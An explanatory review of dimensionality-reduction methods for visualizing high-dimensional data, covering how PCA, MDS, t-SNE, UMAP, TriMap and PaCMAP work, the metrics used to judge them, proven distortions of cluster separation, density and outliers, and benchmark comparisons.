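# Dimensionality reduction for faithful visualization of high-dimensional data

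## What makes a two-dimensional picture of data faithful, and why does it matter?

Dimensionality reduction is a family of methods for drawing high-dimensional data, which have too many measurements per item to plot directly. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) gives as examples a cell nucleus in a breast-cancer dataset, which has about 30 measurements, and a photograph stored as pixel intensities or a document stored as word counts, which has thousands. Each item is a point in a space with one axis per measurement. A dimensionality reduction method computes two new coordinates for every point, and the resulting positions, called the embedding, can be drawn as a scatterplot. Biologists use these plots to sort cells by gene activity, and geneticists use them to look at ancestry.

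The axes of such a plot usually have no units, so a reader looks at which points lie close together and where the groups lie. The picture is faithful to the extent that what the reader sees also holds in the original data, where closeness normally means Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences across all measurements. Local structure consists of each point's nearest neighbours, the few points closest to it. Global structure consists of the relative distances and positions of points and groups that are far apart.

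Local structure and global structure have no single agreed definition, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, but they illustrate the difference with a dataset of planets and moons. An embedding that keeps local structure shows each planet surrounded by its own moons, but the gaps between the planets may be arbitrary. An embedding that keeps global structure puts the planets in the right places, but may pile the moons on top of them. The two kinds of embedding are useful for different questions.

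### Why a flat picture must lose something

Three points can all lie at distance 1 from one another if they form an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at distance 1 from all three has to sit outside the triangle's plane, so a two-dimensional picture cannot preserve all six distances. A unit square, for instance, preserves four of them, but its diagonals measure 1.41. The problem grows with the number of dimensions, since ten dimensions have room for 11 mutually equidistant points, as van der Maaten and Hinton point out. Preserving only neighbours instead of distances does not fully solve the problem. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites a theoretical result that any embedding in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

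The older methods use the two available dimensions to preserve global structure. Principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from 1901, finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and plots each point's position along the two. The result is the flat projection of the data that preserves the most spread. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places the points so that the distances between all pairs match the original distances as closely as possible. In its simplest version, with Euclidean distances, it gives the same picture as PCA.

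How much variation a two-dimensional projection can capture depends on the data. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of the field by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), found that after standard preprocessing, the first two PCA directions captured 49% of the variation in a dataset of mouse brain cells, but under 7% in a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs and under 6% in a set of human genomes. Distances between points also tend to become nearly equal in many dimensions, which leaves little contrast for MDS to reproduce in two dimensions, and on the Wikipedia paragraphs it produced a blur.

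In the early 2000s researchers therefore turned to methods that preserve only the short distances. These methods ran into what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem, which arises because a plane has too little room for the moderately distant points. Suppose points are spread evenly around a chosen point in ten dimensions. Volume grows with the tenth power of the radius, so the shell between radius 1 and radius 2 holds 1,023 times as many points as the ball inside it. In the plane, area grows with the square of the radius, so the ring between the same radii is only three times as large as the disc inside it. If the short distances are drawn to scale, the moderately distant points therefore end up much too far out. In t-SNE's direct predecessor, each of these misplaced pairs exerted a weak pull. Together, the many pulls drew the points into the middle of the picture and prevented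 gaps from opening between natural groups.

t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018), now the most prominent neighbour-based methods, came out of this line of work. They are built to keep neighbours together, whatever the original distances were. The price is visible in the comparison by de Bodt and colleagues of six methods on four datasets: t-SNE had the best scores for local structure, and PCA and MDS had the best scores for global structure.

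### Two test datasets and two scores

Researchers often judge methods on data whose structure they already know. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and hence a point in 784 dimensions. The ten digits form well-separated groups, and Wang and colleagues treat MNIST as a dataset in which local structure matters most, so keeping the sevens together matters more than whether they end up beside the nines. Overall shape matters most in the Mammoth dataset, which has 10,000 points from a Smithsonian 3D scan of a mammoth skeleton, and a good picture has to look like a mammoth. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, compare the task to crushing the animal onto the page like a leaf. Because the original has only three dimensions, anyone can see what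 an embedding has distorted.

The usual score for local structure is neighbour accuracy (KNN accuracy in the literature). It needs labels, such as the digit each image shows. The evaluator hides the label of one point, predicts it from the labels of that point's nearest neighbours in the embedding, and repeats this for every point. The score is the share of correct predictions. The reasoning is that similar items tend to share a label, so an embedding that scatters neighbourhoods will also scatter labels.

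That makes it an indirect test. Shuffling all the sevens among themselves would leave the score unchanged, even though every seven would have new neighbours. The score can also overstate how faithful an embedding is. Wang and colleagues ran a related test with a different classifier, which correctly identified 92.6% of the MNIST digits in a baseline run on the original data and at least 96% in the embeddings from each of the five methods they compared. An embedding contains no information that the data lack. The score rose because the embeddings separated the digits more cleanly, which is not the same as representing the data faithfully.

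Random triplet accuracy measures global structure and needs no labels. The evaluator draws three points at random, takes one as the reference, and checks whether the closer of the other two in the original data is also the closer one in the embedding. The score is the share of triplets that pass, and guessing gives 0.5. Wang and colleagues use a sample because MNIST contains some 57 trillion triplets. Most random triplets span different groups (with ten groups of equal size, 72% involve three), so the score reflects overall layout and depends little on neighbourhoods.

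The triplet score also measures only the order of distances, not their size. Suppose points B and C are at distances 2 and 5 from the reference point in the data, and at distances 3 and 4 in the embedding. B is still nearer, so the triplet counts as correct, even though C has gone from 2.5 times as far away as B to only 1.33 times as far. A high triplet score therefore supports the claim that one group is closer than another, but not a claim about how much closer.

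### The challenge of 2021

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists dimensionality reduction for visualization as the seventh of ten grand challenges for its field, which builds models that people can understand. It includes scatterplots in that field because the limit of two dimensions is a constraint imposed for a human reader. Rudin and her coauthor Haiyang Huang also helped create PaCMAP, a method meant to preserve both local and global structure, so they had a stake in the challenge. The paper poses three open questions about it.

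Challenge 7.1 is how to capture information from the high-dimensional space more accurately. Most recent methods rely mainly on each point's nearest neighbours and discard information that more distant points could provide. Some methods compensate by starting from a PCA layout or by preserving selected distances between non-neighbours. Rudin and colleagues identify a more basic assumption, that the nearest neighbours under the chosen distance, usually Euclidean, are the items that really belong together. This may be false for some data, such as the internal activations of a neural network, and a picture that preserved every neighbourhood would then still misrepresent which items belong together.

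Challenge 7.2 is how to choose the settings. A method often has dozens, including the number of neighbours to preserve, and there are no correct answers to tune them against. On the Mammoth, some settings within the reasonable range broke the skeleton into false clusters (separate groups in the embedding that are not separate in the data) or lost the toes. The usual remedy is to run the method many times and let an expert choose among the results, which takes time and assumes that the expert knows what the data should look like.

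Challenge 7.3 is whether the mapping from many dimensions to two can be made interpretable. With PCA, an analyst can see which original measurements dominate each axis. With most other methods the mapping is too complex for that, so a reader who sees two groups cannot directly tell which measurements separate them. Rudin and colleagues suggest either adding explanatory graphics afterwards or constraining the methods to be explainable from the start.

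Their example is a computational biologist who looks for unknown cell subtypes in gene-activity data. The plot shows a separate group created by a failure of the method, and the biologist mistakes it for a new subtype. The plot alone can't show whether a group is real, and a laboratory can waste a lot of time on each false one. The example is hypothetical, but Huang and colleagues show a similar problem in data on 59,286 blood cells from people with HIV. UMAP put two related kinds of dendritic cell, a type of immune cell, far apart, while t-SNE, PaCMAP and another method, TriMap, put them side by side. Biologists could tell which pictures were right because they already knew that the two kinds are related, but they would not have that knowledge for a cell type that nobody has described before.

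### What people read into the pictures

A misleading plot can also do harm outside the laboratory. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes the criticism of a UMAP plot from a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The project's researchers had coloured the plot by self-reported race, and critics objected that the method had produced its crisp groups. De Bodt and colleagues use 3,450 genomes from 26 populations to explain how this can happen. A person with parents from two continents may appear inside one group, when a faithful plot would place them between the two. This makes the borders between populations look sharper than they are in the genomes.

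In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) examined how common such over-reading is in their own field, which builds interactive graphics for data analysis. They retrieved 312 papers published since 2008, when t-SNE was introduced, and kept 136 that used an existing dimensionality reduction method to display data. Two coders recorded each paper's method, task and stated reason for choosing the method. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. The tasks fell into seven types, and the researchers used earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which methods suit each type.

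| Task | What the analyst reads off the plot | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which items resemble a given item | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which points belong to no group | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | Which groups exist | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance investigation | How unlike two items are | PCA, MDS |
| Class separability investigation | How distinct the labelled classes are | PCA, MDS |
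| Cluster distance investigation | How similar two groups are | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster density investigation | How varied the items within a group are | PCA, MDS |

Most papers used a suitable method for the first three tasks, but a much smaller share did for the other four, largely because analysts used t-SNE and UMAP for these as well. The pattern was the same in papers published after well-known guides had warned against it. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and some that cited faithfulness used t-SNE or UMAP for a task whose results these methods distort.

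The verdicts are coarse because Jeon and colleagues judged suitability by the name of the method. The papers almost never reported their settings, and settings such as t-SNE's perplexity (roughly, how many neighbours each point takes into account) can change what a plot is good for. The review therefore counts mismatches between task and method, but does not establish that any particular plot misled anyone. It may also miss plots that did mislead. The biologist with the false cell type was identifying clusters, which the review counts as a correct use of t-SNE. PCA is also not a safe default for showing distances when the two plotted directions hold only 6% of the variation.

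Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest why the mismatches persist. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to a less familiar method, and two had asked ChatGPT, which recommended the usual methods. Of eight experts on dimensionality reduction, five blamed the polished software libraries for t-SNE and UMAP, which make the alternatives seem harder to use. Two suspected that people like to see well-separated groups. All eight agreed that misuse persists, though Jeon and colleagues had recruited them from researchers who had written about the problem.

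For *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that PCA was used much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, but misinterpretation was still common.

De Bodt and colleagues, who include UMAP's lead author, Leland McInnes, defend two-dimensional embeddings against critics who would give them up altogether. They see the embeddings as tools for exploration, comparable to a microscope. In their own plots, they found unexpected patterns, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts and a common precursor of two different cell types. On this view, a cluster in a plot is a hypothesis that the analyst still has to test by other means. This standard is reasonable, but it presupposes that the analyst did not choose the plot for its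 clusters. Eight of the 12 practitioners whom Jeon and colleagues interviewed had adjusted the settings by hand to get a picture that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated groups.

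## How do t-SNE and UMAP place points, and what do they distort?

Analysts can tune t-SNE and UMAP towards well-separated groups because neither method tries to reproduce distances. Each method converts the distances in the data into similarities, which are high for a point's nearest neighbours and close to zero for almost all other points. It then moves the points around the plane so that similarities computed from their positions there match those from the data as closely as possible. Most of the known distortions result from how the methods define these similarities.

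### t-SNE step by step

t-SNE centres a bell curve (a Gaussian) on each point i in the original data. The similarity of another point j to i is the height of that curve at j, divided by the summed heights at all points k other than i:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

For each i these values sum to 1, and van der Maaten and Hinton interpret p(j|i) as the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour. The user chooses one number, the perplexity, and for each point i t-SNE searches for the width σᵢ at which 2 raised to the entropy of i's probabilities (in bits) equals that number. A point with 30 equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of 30, so the setting acts as an effective number of neighbours. Typical values lie between 5 and 50. The resulting curve is narrower in crowded regions than in sparse ones.

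For n points, t-SNE then combines the two directions into one similarity per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. In the picture it uses a different curve, Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom. With d for the distance between i and j in the embedding,

qᵢⱼ = (1 + d²)⁻¹ / Z,

where Z is the sum of (1 + d²)⁻¹ over all pairs. This curve falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian, so a moderately distant pair can sit far out in the plane and still have the right similarity. That is t-SNE's answer to the crowding problem.

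t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two sets of similarities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). Each term is weighted by pᵢⱼ, so placing close neighbours far apart increases the divergence a lot, while placing distant points close together increases it only slightly, by reducing the similarity left for other pairs.

In the original version the points start as a tiny random cloud, and t-SNE shifts them 1,000 times in the direction that reduces the mismatch. For the first 50 steps it multiplies every p by 4, which pulls natural groups into tight clumps and leaves them room to move past one another. At each step the force between i and j is the difference between a pull and a push:

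attraction = 4pᵢⱼ · d / (1 + d²)

repulsion = 4qᵢⱼ · d / (1 + d²) = (4 / Z) · d / (1 + d²)²

### Why distant points hardly count

The pull depends on p, which is nearly zero for points that are not neighbours. Most modern implementations set p to exactly zero beyond a cutoff of three times the perplexity, as Wang and colleagues point out, so at perplexity 30 only the 90 nearest points attract. The push acts on every pair. Its formula does not include the original distance, and it fades quickly as the points move apart. With Z held fixed, the two forces change with distance as follows.

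| Distance d in the embedding | Attraction factor d/(1+d²) | Repulsion factor d/(1+d²)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

Suppose one group lies moderately far from a point in the data and another lies ten times further away. t-SNE doesn't pull the point towards either group. It pushes the point away from both by the same rule, until they are far enough apart in the plot that the force is negligible. After that, the mismatch barely depends on which group is closer. Wang and colleagues call such methods near-sighted. On photographs of 20 rotating objects, they found that t-SNE's forces on different non-neighbours were almost identical and close to zero.

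Van der Maaten and Hinton stressed that t-SNE's forces act over long distances and can reunite two parts of a cluster that drift apart early in the optimization. The table supports this for true neighbours, whose attraction at distance 10 is still a fifth of its value at distance 1. This attraction does not help position groups that share no neighbours.

### UMAP's neighbour graph

The original paper, *UMAP* (2018), gives the method an elaborate mathematical theory, but the steps make sense without it. UMAP first finds the k nearest neighbours of every point. From each of these distances it subtracts ρᵢ, the distance from i to its closest neighbour, and converts the remainder into a weight:

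w(i→j) = exp(−(distance − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

The closest neighbour therefore always has weight 1, however far away it is. UMAP picks σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, which is 4 for 16 neighbours. It then merges the two weights between each pair of points, w and w′, into w + w′ − ww′, so two weights of 0.5 become 0.75. The resulting graph links each point to its neighbours by edges of varying strength.

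UMAP starts from a spectral embedding (Laplacian eigenmaps), a layout computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. It then goes through the edges one at a time, pulling the two ends together according to the edge's weight and pushing one end away from some randomly drawn non-neighbours. By sampling non-neighbours, UMAP avoids computing a force for every pair of points.

The repulsion between points again does not depend on how far apart they were in the data. In UMAP's plot of the MNIST digits, Wang and colleagues found little force between points more than about 3 units apart, and most pairs were at least that far apart. PaCMAP addresses this by adding attraction between selected pairs of points that are not neighbours.

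UMAP and t-SNE differ mainly in how they balance attraction and repulsion between points. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP attracts more strongly and so produces more compact clusters, while the choice of edge weights matters little. Continuous shapes tend to stay whole when attraction is stronger and to break into groups when repulsion is stronger. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 20,300 cells from primate brain organoids, lab-grown tissue sampled over 120 days. Laplacian eigenmaps arranged the cells by age, but UMAP, and t-SNE even more, emphasized separate clusters and did not show the continuous development.

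### The starting positions and the number of neighbours

The forces do not determine where distant groups go, so their placement depends on the starting positions. For some years UMAP was thought to preserve global structure better than t-SNE, a view supported by an influential comparison on single-cell data by Becht and colleagues (2019). Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, traced the advantage to the starting positions. The comparison had started t-SNE from random positions and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps. When Kobak and Linderman started both methods randomly, both preserved global structure equally poorly, and when they gave both an informative start, t-SNE did as well as UMAP.

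In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, Kobak and Berens (2019) argue that a random start is more arbitrary than a PCA start, even though the latter may impose a layout that t-SNE did not find, because with a random start the arrangement of clusters often depends on the random seed. They also found that the PCA layout survives the optimization without making the final match any worse. Most t-SNE implementations now start from PCA, according to *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2024). The layout of groups in such a plot therefore comes largely from PCA and has the same limits.

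The forces can also distort a layout that starts out correct. Wang and colleagues gave several methods a curve that was already two-dimensional and started the points in their correct positions, but the forces could still break the curve up. When they enlarged the same starting positions a thousandfold, every method returned a perfect curve, but only because the points were too far apart for any force to move them.

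Starting positions can also create false clusters. If part of a group starts far from the rest, or repulsion pushes it away, the attraction may be too weak to bring it back, and one group appears as two.

A low perplexity has a similar effect. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, drew 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, which contains no groups. The plot showed pronounced clumps at perplexity 2 but none at perplexity 30. When each point has few effective neighbours, small sets of points attract mostly one another, and repulsion opens gaps between the sets. A small neighbour count in UMAP can split a group in the same way, because few edges hold the group together.

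Raising the perplexity does not reliably recover global structure. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. t-SNE showed this spacing well at perplexity 50, but when each cluster had 200 points, none of the perplexities they tried showed it well.

### Different data, same picture

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, by Noah Bergam, Szymon Snoeck and Nakul Verma, shows that some of these limits hold at any perplexity and from any starting layout. Their main results use the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance in the data does not change the similarities p. Every term in the numerator and denominator of the formula for p gains the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. Everything t-SNE computes from the similarities therefore stays the same too.

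Adding 100 to every squared distance between points in a dataset does not change the t-SNE plot, provided t-SNE starts from the same positions. But it can make relative distances very different. If two neighbours of a point are at squared distances 1 and 4, the change moves them from distances 1 and 2 to about 10.05 and 10.20, so the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.015. A dataset with the larger distances always exists, though it may need up to n − 1 dimensions for n points.

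Bergam and colleagues measure how distinct clusters are with the silhouette score. For each point, this is the average distance to the nearest other cluster minus the average distance within the point's own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. The average over all points is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for barely distinct ones. They prove in Theorem 3 that for any clustered dataset, and any factor ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset with ε times the original's silhouette score and the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

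They built such an impostor for PBMC3k, a standard dataset of 2,638 blood cells with 50 dimensions after preprocessing. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets were nearly impossible to tell apart, although the clusters were far less distinct in the impostor data. The UMAP plots also looked alike, except that the clusters changed position.

The impostor dataset keeps the order of all distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as in the original. t-SNE therefore represents these neighbours equally faithfully for both datasets. Random triplet accuracy would not reveal the difference between the datasets either. A reader cannot tell from the plot how distinct the clusters are.

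Conversely, Theorem 5 shows that any two plots t-SNE can produce from n points, however different, can come from two datasets whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. This is because shrinking a dataset and then adding a large enough constant to its squared distances makes all the distances nearly equal without changing the plot. Every possible t-SNE plot can therefore come from a dataset whose points are almost equidistant. In a demonstration with 200 equidistant points, changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced strikingly different plots.

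How much this matters depends on where the constant comes from. Random noise spread over many measurements adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and a method that ignores the constant can recover groups that the noise had hidden. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. When they sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, t-SNE kept showing two groups even as the distances became more alike. The plot is right to show distinct clusters if the constant is noise, but it exaggerates them if the constant reflects real differences between all the items, and readers cannot tell which is the case from the plot alone.

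### Clusters and outliers that disappear

t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly. They then added one point at the mean of all the others, and the two clusters vanished from the plot, although PCA still showed them. In so many dimensions, points lie about 1.4 times as far from one another as from the centre, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. It took over much of their similarity and glued the clusters together. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. UMAP withstood a single such point better, but several could still change the shape of its clusters considerably.

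This is a deliberate attack, and ordinary data may contain no such point. It still weakens the idea that follow-up tests will catch a plot's errors, because an analyst can test a false cluster but has no reason to test for one that the plot doesn't show.

t-SNE limits how far an outlier can sit from the other points. By Theorem 9, in any finished embedding of a large dataset, the gap between an outlier and the rest is at most about 3.27 times the diameter of the rest (or about 3.27, if that diameter is less than 1). This holds even if the outlier was a million diameters away in the data. The limit results from how van der Maaten and Hinton defined p. With a simpler definition, an outlier would have had almost no similarity to any other point, and its position in the plot would have been arbitrary. They instead averaged the similarities in the two directions, which guarantees every point a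 total similarity above 1/(2n). If an outlier drifts too far out in the embedding, its total q falls below that amount, and attraction pulls it back.

A gap of three diameters would still be easy to see, so the theorem by itself does not rule out t-SNE for finding outliers. But in experiments the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 diameters, and sometimes the outlier landed among the other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside clusters.

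These results conflict with the review by Jeon and colleagues, which drew on benchmarks and user studies and rated t-SNE and UMAP suitable for identifying outliers. The results and the review may partly concern different things, because a point can be visible at the edge of a group even when the plot hides how extreme it is. For fraud or measurement errors, how far a point deviates often matters most, so distances in the original data are the safer guide.

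### What the plots still get right

Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and, in greater generality, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that if the data contain roughly spherical clusters that are far enough apart, t-SNE separates them in the plot. Bergam and colleagues do not dispute this. However, the proofs do not establish that clusters in a plot exist in the data, which is what a reader has to infer. The conditions are also demanding. Yang and colleagues (2021) collected real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning, and these datasets did not meet the conditions.

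On real data, t-SNE often finds structure that nobody had labelled. In van der Maaten and Hinton's plot of 6,000 MNIST digits, the "continental" sevens formed a small cluster, though the labels do not distinguish them from other sevens. De Bodt and colleagues found clusters for recognizable topics in the Wikipedia paragraphs that PCA and MDS had blurred together, and t-SNE even separated individual countries.

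De Bodt and colleagues also defend the plots as a check on data quality, because they can reveal wrong labels, duplicated samples and differences between laboratory batches. They note that clustering algorithms, which force every item into a discrete group, arguably distort the data more and attract less criticism. The impossibility results do not refute most of this defence, because De Bodt and colleagues rely on neighbours and treat clusters as hypotheses. They also warn against reading anything into the distances between clusters.

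### Why density disappears, and two attempts to restore it

The size of a cluster in the plot is no more reliable than its distance from the others. Wattenberg and colleagues gave t-SNE two clusters, one spread ten times as widely as the other, and the plot showed them at about the same size. This happens because, when all distances within a cluster are ten times as large, the search for σᵢ settles on curves about ten times as wide, so the similarities are nearly the same. UMAP also rescales each neighbourhood. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, link the effect to UMAP's assumption that the data are spread uniformly, and cite Narayan and colleagues' observation that UMAP spreads out dense regions and draws sparse ones too compactly.

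To correct this, Narayan and colleagues (2021) developed densMAP, a version of UMAP, and den-SNE, a version of t-SNE. Both measure a local radius around each point and reward embeddings in which the logarithms of these radii correlate with those in the data. Kazanskii (2026), in *DR-SNE*, argues that correlation is too weak a requirement. If three neighbourhoods have radii of 1, 10 and 100 in the data and 1, 1.26 and 1.58 in the embedding, the logarithms correlate perfectly, although a hundredfold difference has shrunk to less than twofold.

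DR-SNE instead computes each point's concentration, the inverse of the mean distance to its nearest neighbours, and divides it by the dataset average. It takes the logarithm of this ratio in the data and in the embedding, and adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two to t-SNE's mismatch. That penalty would be large in the example above.

Kazanskii compared six methods on seven datasets. On a set of blood cells, the correlation between concentration in the data and in the embedding was 0.03 for UMAP, 0.22 for t-SNE, 0.82 for densMAP and 0.97 for DR-SNE. DR-SNE had the highest correlation on all seven datasets, but this is the quantity it optimizes. On a standard density estimate that was not used in the optimization or the choice of settings, densMAP beat DR-SNE on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, MNIST, every method scored close to zero.

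Restoring density can also distort neighbourhoods and clusters. On the blood cells, a small penalty slightly improved trustworthiness, a score that drops when points that aren't neighbours in the data become neighbours in the embedding. But as Kazanskii strengthened the penalty a hundredfold, the correlation rose from 0.77 to nearly 1, while trustworthiness fell from 0.93 to 0.81 and the silhouette score fell from 0.40 to 0.03, so the clusters almost merged.

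## Can one method keep both neighbourhoods and overall layout?

t-SNE and UMAP lose the overall layout because their forces hardly distinguish between points that are not neighbours. An obvious remedy is to feed a method some information about distant points. TriMap, which Ehsan Amid and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 2019, does so with triplets of points, and PaCMAP does so with selected pairs. A newer method, DREAMS, instead ties t-SNE to a PCA layout.

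### TriMap and where its layout comes from

For each point i, TriMap collects triplets (i, j, k) in which j is closer to i than k is in the data. It combines each of i's 10 nearest neighbours with 5 randomly drawn non-neighbours, which gives 50 triplets, and adds 5 triplets in which both j and k are random points. Each triplet contributes to the loss, the total that the method tries to make small:

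loss = ω · s(i,k) / (s(i,j) + s(i,k)), where s = 1 / (1 + d²)

Here d is the distance between two points in the embedding, and the weight ω grows with the difference between the triplet's two distances in the data. If j lies at distance 1 from i and k at distance 3, the fraction is 0.17. If j and k swap places, it rises to 0.83. TriMap starts from a PCA layout and adjusts it in 400 steps.

TriMap preserves global structure well because it starts from a PCA layout, not because of its random triplets. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the method. The pictures changed little when they left out the random triplets or set all the weights ω to the same value. But when they started TriMap from random positions, the overall layout collapsed, with or without the random triplets.

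The 50 triplets that involve a near neighbour cannot determine the overall layout, because they only require each point's neighbours to be closer to it than its non-neighbours are, and many arrangements of distant groups meet that requirement equally well. The 5 random triplets carry information about the layout, but they are too few to have much effect.

### PaCMAP's three kinds of pairs

PaCMAP replaces the triplets with three kinds of pairs. By default, it gives each point:

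- 10 neighbour pairs, with its nearest neighbours. PaCMAP chooses them by a rescaled distance that allows for some regions of the data being denser than others.
- 5 mid-near pairs. For each one, PaCMAP draws six points at random and takes the second closest. On average, about 29% of the dataset lies closer than such a point.
- 20 further pairs, with randomly drawn non-neighbours.

It attracts the neighbour and mid-near pairs and repels the further pairs. With D = d² + 1, the three loss terms are:

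neighbour pair: D / (10 + D)

mid-near pair: D / (10,000 + D)

further pair: 1 / (1 + D)

PaCMAP multiplies each term by a weight that changes over three stages.

| Steps | Neighbour weight | Mid-near weight | Further weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2 | falls from 1,000 to 3 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 201–450 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The constants 10 and 10,000 determine how far the attraction reaches. The pull on a pair is the rate at which its loss term grows with distance. For neighbour pairs this pull is strongest at a distance of about 2, and for mid-near pairs at about 58. Suppose two points are 50 units apart in the first step. If they are a mid-near pair, the weighted pull is

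1,000 × 2 × 50 × 10,000 / 12,501² ≈ 6.4

If they are a neighbour pair, it is

2 × 2 × 50 × 10 / 2,511² ≈ 0.0003

The mid-near pull is about 20,000 times stronger, but at a distance of 1 the neighbour pull is slightly stronger, at 0.28 against 0.20. Mid-near pairs can therefore move whole regions of the data into place early on. Once the weight on these pairs reaches zero, only short-range forces remain, so the regions tend to stay where they are while PaCMAP refines the neighbourhoods.

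Unlike TriMap, PaCMAP doesn't need PCA to find a layout. It starts from PCA by default, but it still reconstructed the Mammoth when Wang and colleagues started it from random positions. It does need the mid-near pairs. More of the animal's overall shape appeared as the researchers raised the number of these pairs from zero to eight per point, although an extreme number damaged both local and global structure.

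### Six principles for a good loss

Wang and colleagues designed PaCMAP's loss after comparing the losses of successful methods with four of their own that had failed. They drew six principles from the comparison:

1. The loss should grow when a neighbour moves away and shrink when a non-neighbour does.
2. Once a non-neighbour is far enough away, the method should concentrate on pulling neighbours closer.
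3. If a non-neighbour is much too close, pushing it away should take priority.
4. When a neighbour is already very close and non-neighbours are far away, the forces should be small.
5. The forces should be strong when a non-neighbour is too close, and should not grow as it moves away.
6. The pull on a neighbour should be strongest at moderately small distances and fade at large ones, because a plane cannot keep every neighbour.

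One of the failed losses divides the neighbour's D by the non-neighbour's D. Its pull grows as a neighbour moves away, so it is strongest on neighbours that the method has little chance of keeping, and on MNIST the digits overlapped. Another divides the non-neighbour's D by the neighbour's and negates the result. It pushes hardest on points that are already far away, and the digits were crowded together.

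Because they rest on so few examples, the principles are a design guide rather than proven requirements. They also concern only local structure. UMAP satisfies all six but still loses the overall layout, so the choice of which pairs to attract matters too.

### How much PaCMAP gained

Wang and colleagues compared PaCMAP with t-SNE, UMAP, TriMap and LargeVis, a relative of t-SNE, on 12 datasets. They ran each method with three settings and reported its best result on each score. The table gives random triplet accuracy for six of the datasets. This score measures global structure, and guessing gives 0.5.

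| Dataset | t-SNE | UMAP | TriMap | PaCMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth | 0.701 | 0.816 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| COIL-100 (photographs of 100 objects) | 0.577 | 0.568 | 0.633 | 0.718 |
| MNIST | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 0.679 | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.704 | 0.666 |
| Mouse brain cells | 0.715 | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.727 |

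PaCMAP had the highest score on six of the 12 datasets and TriMap on four. PaCMAP scored much higher than UMAP on COIL-100 and the Mammoth, but the two were within 0.01 of each other on six of the ten datasets that UMAP could process. On a coarser test that compares only the centres of the labelled groups, PaCMAP scored lower on MNIST (0.772) than TriMap (0.806) and UMAP (0.793).

PaCMAP kept the overall layout without losing much local structure. TriMap had the worst neighbour accuracy overall and t-SNE arguably the best, with PaCMAP close to the other methods. When a different classifier predicted the labels from the embedding, PaCMAP did best on six of the nine labelled datasets. It was also faster on MNIST, taking 52 seconds compared with 69 seconds for UMAP and 14 minutes for t-SNE.

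The comparison with t-SNE is less reliable, because t-SNE probably started from random positions. Wang and colleagues describe this as its default and mention no other start for these tests. The scores on the Mammoth are consistent with a random start, since t-SNE's triplet accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.038, compared with at most 0.003 for UMAP, TriMap and PaCMAP. Those three methods all had informative starts, which Kobak and Linderman found to be decisive for global structure. Part of t-SNE's deficit may therefore come from its starting positions.

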